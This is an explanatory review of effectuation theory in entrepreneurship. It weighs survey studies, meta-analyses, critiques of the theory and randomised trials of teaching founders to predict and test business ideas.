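3M launched the Post-it note in 1977, and it failed because consumers had not tried it. A year later the company gave out large numbers of free samples in Boise, Idaho, and 90% of the people who tried them said they would buy the notes. By 1980 the notes were on sale nationwide. Sarasvathy and Dew can fairly call this shaping a market, since the samples created demand that had not existed before. It is equally fair for Rapp and colleagues to say that 3M changed its mind after being wrong about what putting the notes in shops would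 achieve. The company had more control over the outcome once its beliefs about the effects of its own actions were more accurate.

### When there is nothing yet to forecast

The best effectual reply is that the critics have misunderstood the founder's situation. Under Knightian uncertainty in its strongest sense, even a cleverer person could not have made the forecast, because there is nothing yet to forecast. Sarasvathy says the biggest assumption behind predictive methods is that "the" future exists to be predicted. Nobody can estimate demand for a product before a founder and her partners have decided what it is. She notes that for about 15 years people did not see the internet as a technology for commerce. An analyst in those years could not have estimated the size of the online retail market without first coming up with the idea of online retail.

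Sarasvathy writes that commitments are deals in the present rather than predictions of future deals, and that each one is enough to make the next step possible. On this view, the venture continues only as long as someone is willing to pay for another step.

This reply also shows a limitation of the feedback model. Its cook knows exactly how many lunches she wants to sell and can measure how far she is from that number. Many founders have no such target. If they are still working out what they want, they have no gap to correct, and neither feedback nor forecasting can determine what their goal should be. As Sarasvathy suggests, talking to possible partners may be the most sensible way to find out.

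So the reply holds for long-range forecasts, which is why asking the founder of a new kind of business for a five-year sales projection can be pointless. But the founder still has to predict the next step. A cook looking for her first customers asks people who work nearby rather than people in another city, because she expects the nearby workers to be more likely to say yes. She also expects those who have paid to turn up for their food. These predictions are easy to check and so ordinary that people hardly notice making them, but the cook couldn't build her business if they were usually wrong.

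Even a commitment can involve a forecast if the money hasn't been paid. Graham's company, Viaweb, talked to nine or ten other possible buyers before Yahoo bought it, and something went wrong every time. He concluded that "it's never a deal till the money's in the bank". A founder who hires staff because a customer has promised to order is predicting that the customer will keep the promise.

A founder also needs to know less about the effects of her actions if she is flexible about the result. The cook who would be equally happy running a restaurant, giving lectures or selling packaged meals can take almost any affordable step that others will support, and decide afterwards whether she likes where it has led. Someone with a fixed aim has to know which steps lead towards it. Sanjay Sarma, who wanted radio tags cheap enough to put everywhere, could let his partners influence the design, but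 he had to be right about what would bring down the price.

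## Do ventures run this way perform better?

Founders who reason effectually tend to report somewhat better results than founders who don't, but founders who plan also report better results. The evidence that either habit causes success is weak, because most of it comes from questionnaires that the founders of surviving firms filled in about themselves.

The theory predicts little about how well a single firm will do, because Sarasvathy expects effectuation to help founders lose less when a venture fails, but not necessarily to make failure rarer. Researchers have mostly measured outcomes such as the sales, profit or growth of firms that are still trading, which are easier to measure than the losses from failure.

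### Asking founders how they reasoned

Recording people as they think aloud takes hours for each person, so researchers who wanted to study hundreds of firms needed a questionnaire, but they were slow to produce one. In their 2012 review, Perry and colleagues found only 29 articles mainly about effectuation, and only 13 of those presented data.

Chandler, DeTienne and colleagues (2011), in *Causation and effectuation processes*, developed a scale that later researchers adapted. They interviewed 35 entrepreneurs by telephone to learn the words founders use to describe starting a firm. Then they wrote 17 statements and asked founders how strongly they agreed with each. The 111 founders who answered ran young firms that made electrical measuring devices or medical instruments. Founders who agreed with one statement about causal reasoning tended to agree with the other statements about it. Answers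 to the statements about effectuation did not follow this pattern, and the statements split into at least three groups.

Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a longer version and sent it to young plastics and software firms, of which 196 replied, about 17% of those they reached. It has seven statements about causal reasoning, such as whether the founders researched their target markets and planned their marketing. The other 13 cover four parts of effectuation:

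- Experimentation: whether the founders tried several products or business models, and whether what they now sell differs from their first idea.
- Affordable loss: whether they were careful not to commit more than they could afford to lose.
- Flexibility: whether they let the business evolve and took opportunities as they arose.
- Pre-commitments: whether they used agreements and advance commitments from customers and suppliers.

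The correlations among these four parts are surprisingly weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the highest was .31, between affordable loss and flexibility. Pre-commitments barely correlated with the other three parts but had a correlation of .39 with causal reasoning, so Chandler and colleagues concluded that both kinds of founder use them.

Chandler and colleagues treat effectuation as the sum of separate parts that need not rise together, just as a household's wealth is the sum of its savings, house and pensions. This is a legitimate way to build a measure, but two founders with the same effectuation score may have behaved quite differently, one by limiting losses and the other by changing the product five times. A statistical model with five separate habits, and no overall "effectuation" behind them, fitted the answers just as well. Chandler and colleagues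 kept the overall concept because they found Sarasvathy's argument for it persuasive and thought it too early to drop it.

They also checked whether founders facing more uncertainty reported more effectuation, as the theory predicts. Experimentation rose with uncertainty (a correlation of .31) and causal reasoning fell (−.25). Flexibility and affordable loss were not clearly related to uncertainty, and pre-commitments were less common where uncertainty was high (−.19). That last result seems to contradict the theory's prediction, but it may only mean that founders who had secured commitments felt less uncertain afterwards.

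### What the scale misses

The scale has no statement about relying on forecasts, which Sarasvathy now treats as the deciding difference between the two kinds of reasoning. It also barely covers starting from one's means. An early statement about weighing up available means did not fit the pattern of answers. The final version has only one statement on the subject, about adapting to the resources the firm had, and it counts towards flexibility.

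Some statements measure what happened to a firm instead of how its founder reasoned. A founder whose detailed plan failed and who had to sell something else will agree that the product is very different from what she first imagined, and so will score high on experimentation. Similarly, a planner who signs a supply contract for a product she has already designed can score as high on pre-commitments as a founder who lets a customer redesign hers, because the statements don't cover whether the partner changed anything.

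Few people like to say that they were careless with money, and Chandler and colleagues acknowledge that founders may respond to the affordable-loss statements with the answer that sounds responsible. They also asked five outside researchers to sort the effectuation statements into the four parts, and agreement on affordable loss was only 60%.

### Planning, effectuation or both?

*Get It Together!* (Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, 2016), the largest of these surveys to test the two kinds of reasoning together, used an adapted version of the scale. It analysed answers from 1,453 people in 25 countries who were running a business while enrolled at a university. Their average age was 31. About half had no employees, and the median business had sales of about €12,500 a year, so most of these founders ran much smaller businesses than the heads of large companies whom Sarasvathy recorded.

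The students rated their firm's sales, market share and profit against those of competitors, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Smolka and colleagues then estimated how strongly each kind of reasoning was associated with these ratings, controlling for factors including the founder's age, working hours and experience and the firm's age, size, industry and region. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on causal reasoning rated their firm's performance .23 standard deviations higher on average, and the difference for effectuation was .12 (both standardised coefficients).

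Founders who scored one standard deviation higher on causal reasoning rated their firms about a third of a point higher, compared with about 0.18 of a point for effectuation. Much of this gap arises because founders differed more in how much they planned than in how much they used effectuation. Per point on the questionnaire, the increase in rating is almost the same, about 0.20 for causal reasoning and 0.17 for effectuation. The survey is therefore weak evidence that planning matters more than effectuation.

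The parts of effectuation had very different relationships with performance.

| What the founders reported | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | .21 |
| Pre-commitments | .13 |
| Flexibility | .10 |
| Experimentation | .03 (not significant) |
| Affordable loss | −.06 |

The negative figure for affordable loss is small and depends on what the analysis holds constant. Taken alone, affordable loss had a slightly positive correlation with performance (.09). Smolka and colleagues suggest that the rule's value lies in avoiding losses and that firms generally do better when their founders commit more resources. Dew and colleagues similarly expect that founders who use the rule will often invest too little in ventures that survive. A survey of firms still in business would reflect this underinvestment but miss the benefit to founders who closed their firms with small losses.

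Smolka and colleagues also found that the two kinds of reasoning reinforced each other, so founders who did a lot of both reported better results than the separate effects would imply. The extra effect was statistically significant but small. Including it raised the share of explained variation in performance from 21.7% to 22.4%. Of the four parts of effectuation, only experimentation worked better when combined with planning. A founder might set a production schedule for the year and still change the product's features when customers complain.

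A simpler comparison gives less support for combining the two. Smolka and colleagues classed founders as balanced if their two scores were within a point and a half of each other, and nearly three-quarters were. The 20% who were mainly effectual reported worse performance than the balanced group, but the 7% who were mainly causal, about 136 people, did just as well. Mainly effectual founders might therefore gain by planning more, but there is no clear sign that mainly causal founders would gain by becoming more effectual. Because the mainly causal group was small, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

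### Combining many studies

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined the results of studies published in the *Journal of Business Venturing*, covering 9,897 new ventures, to estimate the average relationship between effectuation and performance. There was no scale for effectuation yet, so the review used measures from the original studies that could stand in for its principles. For partnerships, for example, it used the number of a firm's alliances and the presence of outsiders on its board.

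According to Smolka and colleagues, this review drew on 28 studies and found that ventures did better when they scored higher on starting from means, partnerships and making use of surprises. It found no significant relationship between affordable loss and performance. The sample is large, but the measures are only loose stand-ins for effectual reasoning. For example, a drug company may sign ten alliances as part of a detailed ten-year plan, and a firm may have outsiders on its board because its investors insisted. The result shows that some things effectual founders seek, such as partners, are associated with better performance, but it is much weaker evidence about the reasoning that led the founders to seek them.

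Newer meta-analyses could use studies designed to measure effectuation. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021) found that it was generally associated with better firm performance. *The impact of decision-making styles (effectuation logic and causation logic)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined 31 studies with 11,600 observations and found positive relationships for both kinds of reasoning, with a slightly stronger one for effectuation. Among the student founders, causation had the stronger relationship, which is another reason not to make much of the difference.

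These averages do not settle whether ventures run this way perform better. The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so they are not independent confirmations. Pooling also reduces random error but leaves any bias that the studies share. If most of them relied on each founder to report both her reasoning and her results, any bias from that method remains in the average.

*Effectuation (EF) and Causation (CS) on Venture Performance*, a 2023 article in the *Entrepreneurship Research Journal*, found less favourable results for effectuation. Founders who used causal reasoning had faster revenue growth and rated their venture's performance and funding more highly. Effectuation was associated with slower profit growth, possibly because experiments cost money before they bring any in, or because founders with disappointing profits started to try new things. One article does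 not outweigh 31 studies, but it suggests that the answer may depend on whether researchers measure profit growth or ask founders for their general opinion. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the relationships depended on how a study measured performance.

There is also a separate, larger body of research on business plans. Smolka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, who found that new and small firms with a written plan did better, as did those that engaged in planning, although the size of the benefit varied with the firm's age and the surrounding culture. Effectuation may well help, but the evidence does not support the idea that founders would do better to stop planning.

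### Where effectuation seems to help most

If effectual reasoning is useful because it replaces unreliable forecasts, it should help most where forecasting is hardest. Some of the results fit this. Chen and colleagues found a stronger relationship with performance in high-technology industries and in emerging economies. In both, founders may have fewer dependable figures from the past to plan with. (Zhang and colleagues also found that a country's level of development mattered, but their abstract is unclear about which kind of reasoning suits emerging markets better.)

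Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship was stronger in older firms, although Sarasvathy expects effectual reasoning to matter most when a venture is young. Older firms may have the money and reputation to make better use of surprises and partners. Flexible firms that did badly may also have closed before anyone could survey them, leaving only the successful ones in the older group.

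Research projects inside large companies allow a more direct comparison, because some aim for something new and others for a small improvement. Brettel, Mauer and colleagues compared the two kinds in *Corporate effectuation* (2012). According to Smolka and colleagues' summary, effectuation was associated with better output and efficiency in highly innovative projects, while causal reasoning improved the outcomes of projects with little innovation. We would expect this from Sarasvathy's distinction between kinds of uncertainty. A team working on an unfamiliar device lacks the earlier test data that a team making an existing pump 5% quieter can rely on.

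Brettel and colleagues treated causal and effectual reasoning as opposite ends of one scale, which limits how far their results can be compared with those of the other studies. A project that scored high on one had to score low on the other, so the study can't show whether a team would do better by combining them. Chandler and colleagues measured the two separately, and the student founders who scored high on one usually scored high on the other too (a correlation of .58). Company researchers also have salaries and someone else's budget, so a study of their projects is weak evidence about what founders can afford to lose.

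### Investors who stress control

Angel investors are useful to study because each may back many ventures, leaving a record that includes failures. In a 2009 study by Wiltbank and colleagues, investors who emphasised control had fewer failures and no fewer successes. The researchers measured this emphasis by giving investors hypothetical decisions about an innovative computer company, according to Chandler and colleagues.

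The study comes closer to testing Sarasvathy's claim than a survey of surviving firms would, because it includes failures. It also asked about an imaginary company, which makes it less likely that investors reinterpreted their past decisions to fit the results. But the investors answered after making their investments, and experience may have shaped their answers. For example, an investor who has lost money on ventures he barely influenced might start to demand better forecasts, while one whose advice has helped several firms will feel confident that he can influence the next. Investors who prefer control may also choose different firms, such as ones close enough to visit or ones in steadier industries.

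Wiltbank's co-authors were Read, Dew and Sarasvathy, and Read also led the first meta-analysis. It is normal for the people who develop a theory to test it first, but the findings would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the theory replicated them with other investors.

### Why the surveys cannot show cause and effect

Most of these studies asked the same person how the venture was run and how well it performed. An optimistic founder may rate her flexibility, planning and performance highly, regardless of how good they are. If optimism had a correlation of .5 with both the effectuation score and the performance rating, it would by itself produce a correlation of .25 between them. The actual correlation among the student founders was .29. Nobody measured their optimism, so its real contribution is unknown, but even a moderate effect could explain much of that correlation.

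Some people also tend to agree with any statement, and some of the students surveyed may have done this. Chandler's experimentation scale includes one reversed statement, that the product is essentially the same as the founder originally conceived it. People who agree with this should disagree that the product is substantially different. Among the students, including the reversed statement made the scale noticeably less consistent, and Smolka and colleagues removed it. The correlation between planning and experimentation was also .55 among the students, compared with .06 among the 196 firms in Chandler's survey. The samples differ in other ways, but a habit of agreeing would help to explain both results.

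To guard against bias, Smolka and colleagues promised confidentiality, collected answers online and checked that no single factor accounted for most of the variation in them. They concede that bias could remain, and the check would detect only a very large one. They defend founders' own performance ratings by citing research in which such ratings agreed closely with financial results. This supports the ratings, but there is no similar check on whether founders accurately remember how they reasoned. The average business in the sample was five years old, and founders who know how their business turned out may remember an accident as flexibility or a guess as a plan.

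Leaving out failed firms could make a survey misleading even if everyone answered accurately. Suppose 100 founders act flexibly and 100 follow plans. Thirty of the flexible founders' firms survive, and all are rated 6 out of 7 for performance. Sixty of the planners' firms survive, with 30 rated 6 and 30 rated 4. A survey of the survivors would give flexible founders an average of 6 and planners an average of 5, so flexibility would look better. Yet each approach produced 30 firms rated 6, and 70 of the flexible founders' firms failed, compared with 40 of the planners'.

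Success may also lead founders to use effectuation. A firm with money in the bank can afford to take up an unexpected opportunity, and customers are more willing to order in advance from a company that is doing well. Among the student founders, pre-commitments and flexibility were the two parts of effectuation that were clearly and positively related to performance, and success makes both easier. The same doubt applies to causal reasoning, since a firm with steady sales has more to plan with and can pay someone to plan.

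Finally, some trait of the founders may lead to both effectual reasoning and better performance. The 2023 article on venture performance and founders' dispositions found that people who believe they control what happens to them used more effectual and more causal reasoning. They may also work harder, persist longer or rate their firms more generously. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, as Smolka and colleagues did for working hours.

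### Is effectuation a good theory?

Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) argued in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* that the theory was largely too vague to test. If so, better data would not help much. They judged it against twelve criteria for how well it builds on earlier work and observation, how well it explains what it describes, and whether researchers and founders can use it. They concluded that it failed one criterion outright and partly failed eight, and they could not decide on the other three.

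Arend and colleagues' most serious complaint is that the theory leaves out competitors. A new firm survives only if enough customers prefer what it offers to the alternatives, so an account of how firms succeed should include rivals for those customers. Effectuation's defenders can reply that nobody knows who the rivals are in a market that does not yet exist. Arend and colleagues accept that rivals are hard to identify in such a market but rightly deny that this justifies ignoring them, because a founder who doesn't know who will copy her product can still consider how easy it would be to copy.

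They also object that the theory describes how its parts connect without explaining why. For example, having more means could help a founder by giving her more to work with, or hurt her by removing the pressure to be inventive. If the theory is compatible with either result, neither can count against it. The theory is also unclear about when to use effectuation. Sarasvathy says that it suits uncertain situations, but not how uncertain they must be, or what measure of success would show that it was the better choice.

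Arend and colleagues write that much of the theory had already appeared in work on improvisation, experimentation and bricolage. They also write that its supporters neglected evidence that supports planning, including research in which planning helped new firms survive, and they criticise the reliance on 27 founders and an imaginary company. But they give Sarasvathy credit for having several people rate the transcripts, and for drawing hypotheses from the founders' answers to one problem and checking them against the answers to another. That check was limited because the same founders solved both problems.

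Effectuation failed one criterion outright, but that criterion is the least convincing. It requires a theory to identify at least one stable state, in which everything the theory describes holds steady long enough to measure. Arend and colleagues found none, because effectuation is a process of constant change. But the settled product at the end of Sarasvathy and Dew's chain of commitments seems to be a stable state, even if nobody has said precisely how to recognise it.

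### The reply

Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, accused the critics of attacking a straw man. The reply is correct that Sarasvathy had rejected some of the assumptions the critics attributed to the theory. For instance, the critics wrote as if effectual founders could expect to succeed, but her original article said that effectuation was unlikely to reduce the chance of failure.

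Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues also complained that the critics had overlooked most of the research, listing 85 relevant works that the critics had not cited, compared with 26 that they had. Most of the 28 studies with data on the list had samples of fewer than 20, and many were case studies. These can show how founders reason in a particular setting, but not whether effectual ventures usually perform better. The only study listed as a randomised experiment involved 93 business students and examined what leads beginners to use effectual reasoning.

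In their reply, Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues mainly defend effectuation as a pragmatist theory, to be judged by whether it is useful instead of whether it is true. They argue that Arend and colleagues applied standards meant for theories about a fixed world to one about a world that people are still making. The critics rejected this defence, and it does not remove the need for evidence. Finding out whether a way of reasoning is useful requires comparing people who use it with people who don't, on some outcome that matters to them. Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues also cite the study of corporate research projects as a rigorous test, and they can't accept ordinary tests only when the results are favourable.

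However, they called the research "as yet incomplete, inconsistent in places" and listed seven areas that needed work. One was when founders should switch between causal and effectual reasoning. Another was the meaning of control. They wrote that researchers, themselves included, seemed to confuse control as a strategy (acting on what one can influence) with control as a result (getting the outcome one wants). The claim that control can replace prediction is much easier to defend if control means the strategy rather than the result.

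Reuber, Fischer and Coviello (2016) were more patient in *Deepening the Dialogue*, a commentary published with the reply. They argued that theories develop as many people use and revise them, so critics should ask whether researchers are coming to agree on what a theory's terms mean. Effectuation does not yet meet this standard either, because the parts of Chandler's scale barely correlate and researchers still disagree about whether effectual and causal reasoning are opposites.

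### Which objections later work has met

Researchers have answered some of the criticisms since 2015. Smolka and colleagues' study and the two recent meta-analyses tested effectuation on far more founders than the original 27, and two of the three gave causal reasoning as much attention as effectuation. Dew and colleagues' 2015 survey added new expert founders. Arend and colleagues had also asked for a precisely specified environment for comparing effectuation with the alternatives, which Welter and Kim's simulation provided.

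This research still largely leaves out competition. Chandler's scale mentions competitors only in the causal part, as something to analyse, and neither recent meta-analysis lists the strength of competition among the conditions that changed its results. Flexible founders might do well in a new market with little competition and badly once a large company enters it, and the meta-analyses' averages would not show the difference.

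These studies also haven't measured what Sarasvathy says effectuation achieves. A direct test would follow founders from before their first sale, including those whose ventures closed, and record how much each had lost and whether they could afford to start again. Researchers would also have to assign founders to one approach or the other at random, to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the kind of person who adopts it.

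## What do randomised trials show about predicting and testing?

Researchers have run several randomised trials of training for founders. In most of them, the training taught founders to make predictions and test them. Random assignment makes these trials better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys.

Although few of the trials included training in effectuation, they are relevant to Sarasvathy's claim that control makes prediction unnecessary. If founders do better after learning to predict and test, prediction helps them even at a stage when she expects it to be unreliable.

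### Two ways to test a business idea

The entrepreneur Eric Ries popularised the lean startup method in 2011, building on earlier work by Steve Blank. A founder breaks a business plan into guesses, such as who the customers are and what they would pay, and tests each one quickly and cheaply. She might interview customers, give them a minimum viable product (the simplest version they can try), or run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions that vary in one feature. If a guess proves wrong, she changes that part of the business, which Ries calls a pivot.

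The scientific approach adds a step before testing. The founder writes down a theory of why the business would create value, then derives hypotheses that could be false, tests them and decides based on the results.

*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam who wants to sell cooking gas to households that burn charcoal. If she uses lean startup, she interviews at least ten likely customers and learns that families want to cook faster and clean up less, while single people want cheap, easy meals. She decides against selling to single people and lends families a gas canister to see whether they use it.

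If she uses the scientific approach, she starts by asking why people burn charcoal. They may not know that gas is cleaner, may not be able to afford it, or may have nowhere nearby to buy it. Each explanation calls for a different business and a different test. She runs the tests and finds that people could afford the gas but not a full cylinder at once, so she lets them pay as they go.

Her theory consists mostly of beliefs about how people will respond to what she does. Rapp and colleagues argued that effectual founders need such beliefs too.

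### The Italian and British trials

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues ran the first trial in Milan in 2016 and reported it in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). They followed 116 Italian start-ups, collecting data 16 times over about a year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which funds and catalogues such trials, the start-ups took a free four-month course with five four-hour lectures and five one-hour mentoring sessions. Both groups learned to get market feedback and judge whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one group to predict how their idea would perform and to test their hypotheses rigorously, while letting the other group follow its own intuitions.

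In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) combined this trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms. They held one of the later trials in Turin to attract technology companies and another in London, which also admitted established small firms. In each trial, both groups learned about interviews, surveys, A/B tests and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of the nine main parts of a business. The control group used the canvas for an overview of their business. The scientific group also had to explain why the parts of their business would work together to create value, and turn that explanation into hypotheses.

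The table shows how much the scientific training changed each outcome. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Share who abandoned their idea | Number of radical pivots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = .647) | +0.26 (p = .021) | +€10,799 (p = .125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = .044) | +0.01 (p = .860) | +€1,517 (p = .136) |
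| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = .084) | −0.47 (p = .194) | +€3,254 (p = .027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = .035) | −0.04 (p = .588) | +€12,228 (p = .164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = .001) | −0.05 (p = .486) | +€6,999 (p = .030) |

### Giving up and changing course

The clearest effect of scientific training is that more founders gave up their ideas. In the first trial, 40% of the trained founders stopped within nine months, compared with 35% of the others, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Submit trial*. With 116 firms, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Across all four trials, the increase was 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 16). This is a large effect, since only 34% of all the founders stopped during follow-up. The trained founders also stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average (p = .009).

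Camuffo and colleagues count stopping early as a benefit, because people often persist with ideas that have no future. But some of the abandoned ideas might have succeeded, perhaps after a partner had changed them. Stopping early may also have saved founders money, which matters to Sarasvathy too, but the trials did not report how much each founder lost.

The trials also measured radical pivots, which Camuffo and colleagues define as major changes to what a firm offers or to the customers it serves. In the first trial, 49% of the scientifically trained founders pivoted at least once, compared with 21% of the others. The later trials did not replicate this result, and across all four trials the training had no clear effect on the average number of radical pivots. But it made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once (p = .003) and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more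 than twice (p = .001).

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that the training leads founders to make a few changes rather than none or many. There is good evidence that it makes founders more likely to make exactly one change and less likely to make more than two, but its effects on making no changes and on making exactly two are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Camuffo and colleagues explain these results with a rule. A founder estimates an idea's chance of success and commits to it if the chance is above a threshold. Otherwise, she moves on to another idea she expects to pass, or stops if she has none. Suppose she gives her current idea a 40% chance and her next best idea 35%. With a threshold of 30% she commits to the current idea, but with a threshold of 50% she stops. On this account, training makes founders more doubtful, which raises the threshold. It also helps them try their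 best ideas first, so an early pivot is more likely to be worthwhile than a late one. Camuffo and colleagues developed this explanation to fit the results, so the trials do not test it.

### The effect on revenue

Scientifically trained firms averaged €6,999 more in revenue than the others, and the average for all firms was about €15,750. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly €700 to €13,300, so the true effect could be very small or nearly as large as the average firm's revenue.

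Even this may understate the uncertainty. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few very large firms can easily shift the average. The raw correlation between training and revenue was .04. If the 759 firms were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about a quarter of the time. The much lower p-value of .030 depends on adjusting for trials and instructors, and on how the researchers grouped the firms when they calculated the uncertainty. All four estimates are positive, which is reassuring, but only Turin's is statistically significant by itself.

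The training also had only a modest effect on how founders thought. Research assistants phoned the founders about once a month and used their answers to score how scientifically they made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score by 0.32, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A stronger change in reasoning might have a larger effect. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that raising the score by a full point would add about €20,000 in revenue (p = .038), but this assumes that the training affected revenue only by making founders more scientific.

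### Which founders benefit?

Novelli and Spina (2024), in *Making business model decisions like scientists*, studied 261 British firms with fewer than ten employees. These are evidently the same firms as in the London trial, so the study adds detail but no independent confirmation. The founders attended 21 hours of classes, and the researchers followed them until nine months after the start.

On average, the training had no clear effect on revenue (p = .46), and the estimate was slightly negative. Camuffo and colleagues' estimate for the London trial was positive, at €12,228, but also not statistically significant. The estimates probably differ because Novelli and Spina used the logarithm of revenue, which gives the largest firms less weight.

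Before the course, each founder had estimated the chance that they would radically change their business. Novelli and Spina treated a low chance as a sign that the business model was already well developed. The effect of the training depended strongly on this answer (p = .002):

- For founders who were certain they would make a radical change, it reduced revenue by about two-thirds.
- For founders who gave the average answer, a 44% chance, it reduced revenue by about 12%.
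- For founders who gave a 17% chance, it raised revenue by about 46%. (Novelli and Spina give 38%, because they read a difference in logarithms as a percentage.)

The estimated effect changes from negative to positive at a chance of about 37%. These figures come from a straight line that Novelli and Spina fitted to the data from all the firms, so they are least reliable at the extremes.

Novelli and Spina compare two imaginary fitness companies. One has not decided whether to drive a gym van to customers, send trainers to their homes or open small gyms in their neighbourhoods. The other has settled on portable gyms in residential areas. Scientific training helps the second company refine its plan but leads the first to re-examine everything. Meanwhile, untrained rivals take whatever opportunities come up. Consistent with this, the training made founders with less developed plans less certain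 about their future revenue. Neither confidence nor work experience explained the pattern.

The founders with the least settled plans did worse after learning to predict and test. This fits Sarasvathy's view that founders need causal reasoning more as a firm grows, since she would expect these founders to gain most from effectual reasoning. But nine months may be too short for a thorough rethink to pay off. Novelli and Spina randomised the training but not how settled each founder's plans were, so some other difference between the firms may explain the pattern. Both Milan trials recruited early-stage start-ups, yet their estimates for revenue were positive, though uncertain.

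### Does a theory help?

In the European trials, both groups learned ways of gathering evidence, but only the scientific group learned to connect a theory, hypotheses and tests, so those trials can't separate the value of the theory from the value of the testing. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this in Tanzania by teaching hypothesis testing to both groups.

The researchers assigned 76 agricultural entrepreneurs to a lean startup course and 75 to a course that also taught them to develop a theory first. Each course lasted 24 hours. The projects included buns enriched with sweet potato and a soy-based baby formula. They collected data six times between April 2021 and July 2022.

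Entrepreneurs who learned to develop a theory made $1,494 more profit on average (p = .008). That is more than Tanzania's average annual income of about $1,100 per person. Their revenue was $1,548 higher, but this difference is less certain (p = .148).

Agarwal and colleagues left out four projects with sales about 60 times the average of the rest, and capped the most extreme of the remaining figures, which they had not planned to do when they registered the trial. Three of the four excluded projects were in the theory group, so leaving them out reduced that group's average revenue. The results were similar with other caps and with no cap.

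The theory group may have done better because its members made changes that fitted together. They were 20 percentage points more likely to change both the core of the business, such as the product or customers, and its operations, such as how they sold the product. For example, the entrepreneur who lets people pay for gas as they use it also has to change how she collects the money.

Almost as many entrepreneurs gave up in the theory group (seven) as in the lean startup group (eight). Nine of these fifteen later started an entirely new project, which supports Sarasvathy's advice to judge founders over more than one venture.

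### What the control groups were doing

None of these trials directly compares prediction with effectuation. The report on the first trial describes founders' usual habits as a mix of trial and error, effectuation and confirmatory search (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes). The researchers left the control group to these habits and did not train anyone in effectuation. The control founders might have done better if they had learned to limit their losses and seek commitments.

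The control groups probably used little effectuation. In the first trial, founders had on average less than a year of start-up experience, and most of the inexperienced business students who did Sarasvathy's think-aloud task reasoned causally. The control groups in the later trials also learned to use the business model canvas, which Sarasvathy regards as a causal tool.

The trials therefore show that careful prediction and testing can help inexperienced founders decide when to stop, and perhaps increase their revenue. This weakens the claim that prediction is irrelevant to new ventures, but leaves open whether effectuation would work even better.

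The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Camuffo and Gambardella helped develop the scientific approach and worked on all these studies except the separate analysis of the London firms, which was written by people who worked with them on the four-trial study. Independent replication would help here, as it would for effectuation.

### Training founders in effectuation

*The Effectiveness of the Effectuation Approach on Opportunity Identification and Pursuit* (Zhu, Bischoff and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 43 small-business owners in Uganda. One group received effectuation training, which taught them to look for opportunities in the means they already had. The other received creativity training based on brainstorming. Both groups identified and pursued more business opportunities after the training, but the increases were larger in the effectuation group.

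This is evidence that starting from one's means helps people find opportunities. But Zhu and colleagues taught mainly the first of the five principles, and they counted opportunities without measuring what they earned, so a shopkeeper who pursues four poor ideas would score higher than one who pursues a single good one. With only 43 owners, the size of any difference is also very uncertain.

*Training and Entrepreneurial Decision Making Revisited* offers a more direct comparison of scientific training, effectuation training and training in heuristics (simple rules of thumb), with a control group. All three kinds of training made founders less likely to give up and raised their revenue. Founders who learned heuristics made the fewest errors of judgment and pivoted most effectively. Scientific training was associated with higher revenue but more errors, and effectuation training had moderate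 effects. The weight this ranking deserves depends on the size of the differences and how the researchers assigned people to the courses. No other trial appears to compare the effects of effectuation training and the scientific approach on venture results.

The finding that training made founders less likely to give up may be consistent with the European trials, because the control groups in those trials also took a course. Any course might encourage founders to continue, with a scientific course encouraging them less than an ordinary one.

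Innovation Growth Lab's *Accelerating the Development of Entrepreneurial Enterprise* describes a planned series of randomised trials of ways to teach effectuation to novices. The trials would test how well the teaching works, so they may not show whether the novices' ventures do better.

### Hypothesis tests and commitments

In a 2024 article, Sarasvathy responds to this line of research in more general terms. She accepts that founders should learn the scientific method, and cites the first Milan trial as part of the case for teaching it. But she argues that a hypothesis test takes the market as given, because it treats whether customers want something as a question that already has an answer. A commitment can change that answer, because the person who makes it helps to decide what the product will be.

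She also argues that founders can't learn from testing where good hypotheses come from, which customers they have overlooked, or how many times to pivot before stopping. She thinks effectual founders avoid these problems because they base what they build on commitments.

She quotes Marc Randolph, a co-founder of Netflix, who says that on the first day he could not have told which of his seven start-ups would be the big hit. This is a good reason to distrust a founder's first guess but a weaker objection to testing, which founders do because they can't tell on the first day which ideas will work.

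Suppose a founder offers a new type of oven to 20 restaurants and decides beforehand to continue only if at least six order one. If only two do, the scientific approach says her hypothesis has failed, so she changes the idea or stops. An effectual founder would take the two orders, ask those restaurants which changes they would pay for, and try to recruit others with their help. Stopping saves the scientific founder a lot of money if restaurants' needs are fixed. But if the two customers would have helped design an oven that many others wanted, she has given up a market that her test could not detect because it did not exist yet.

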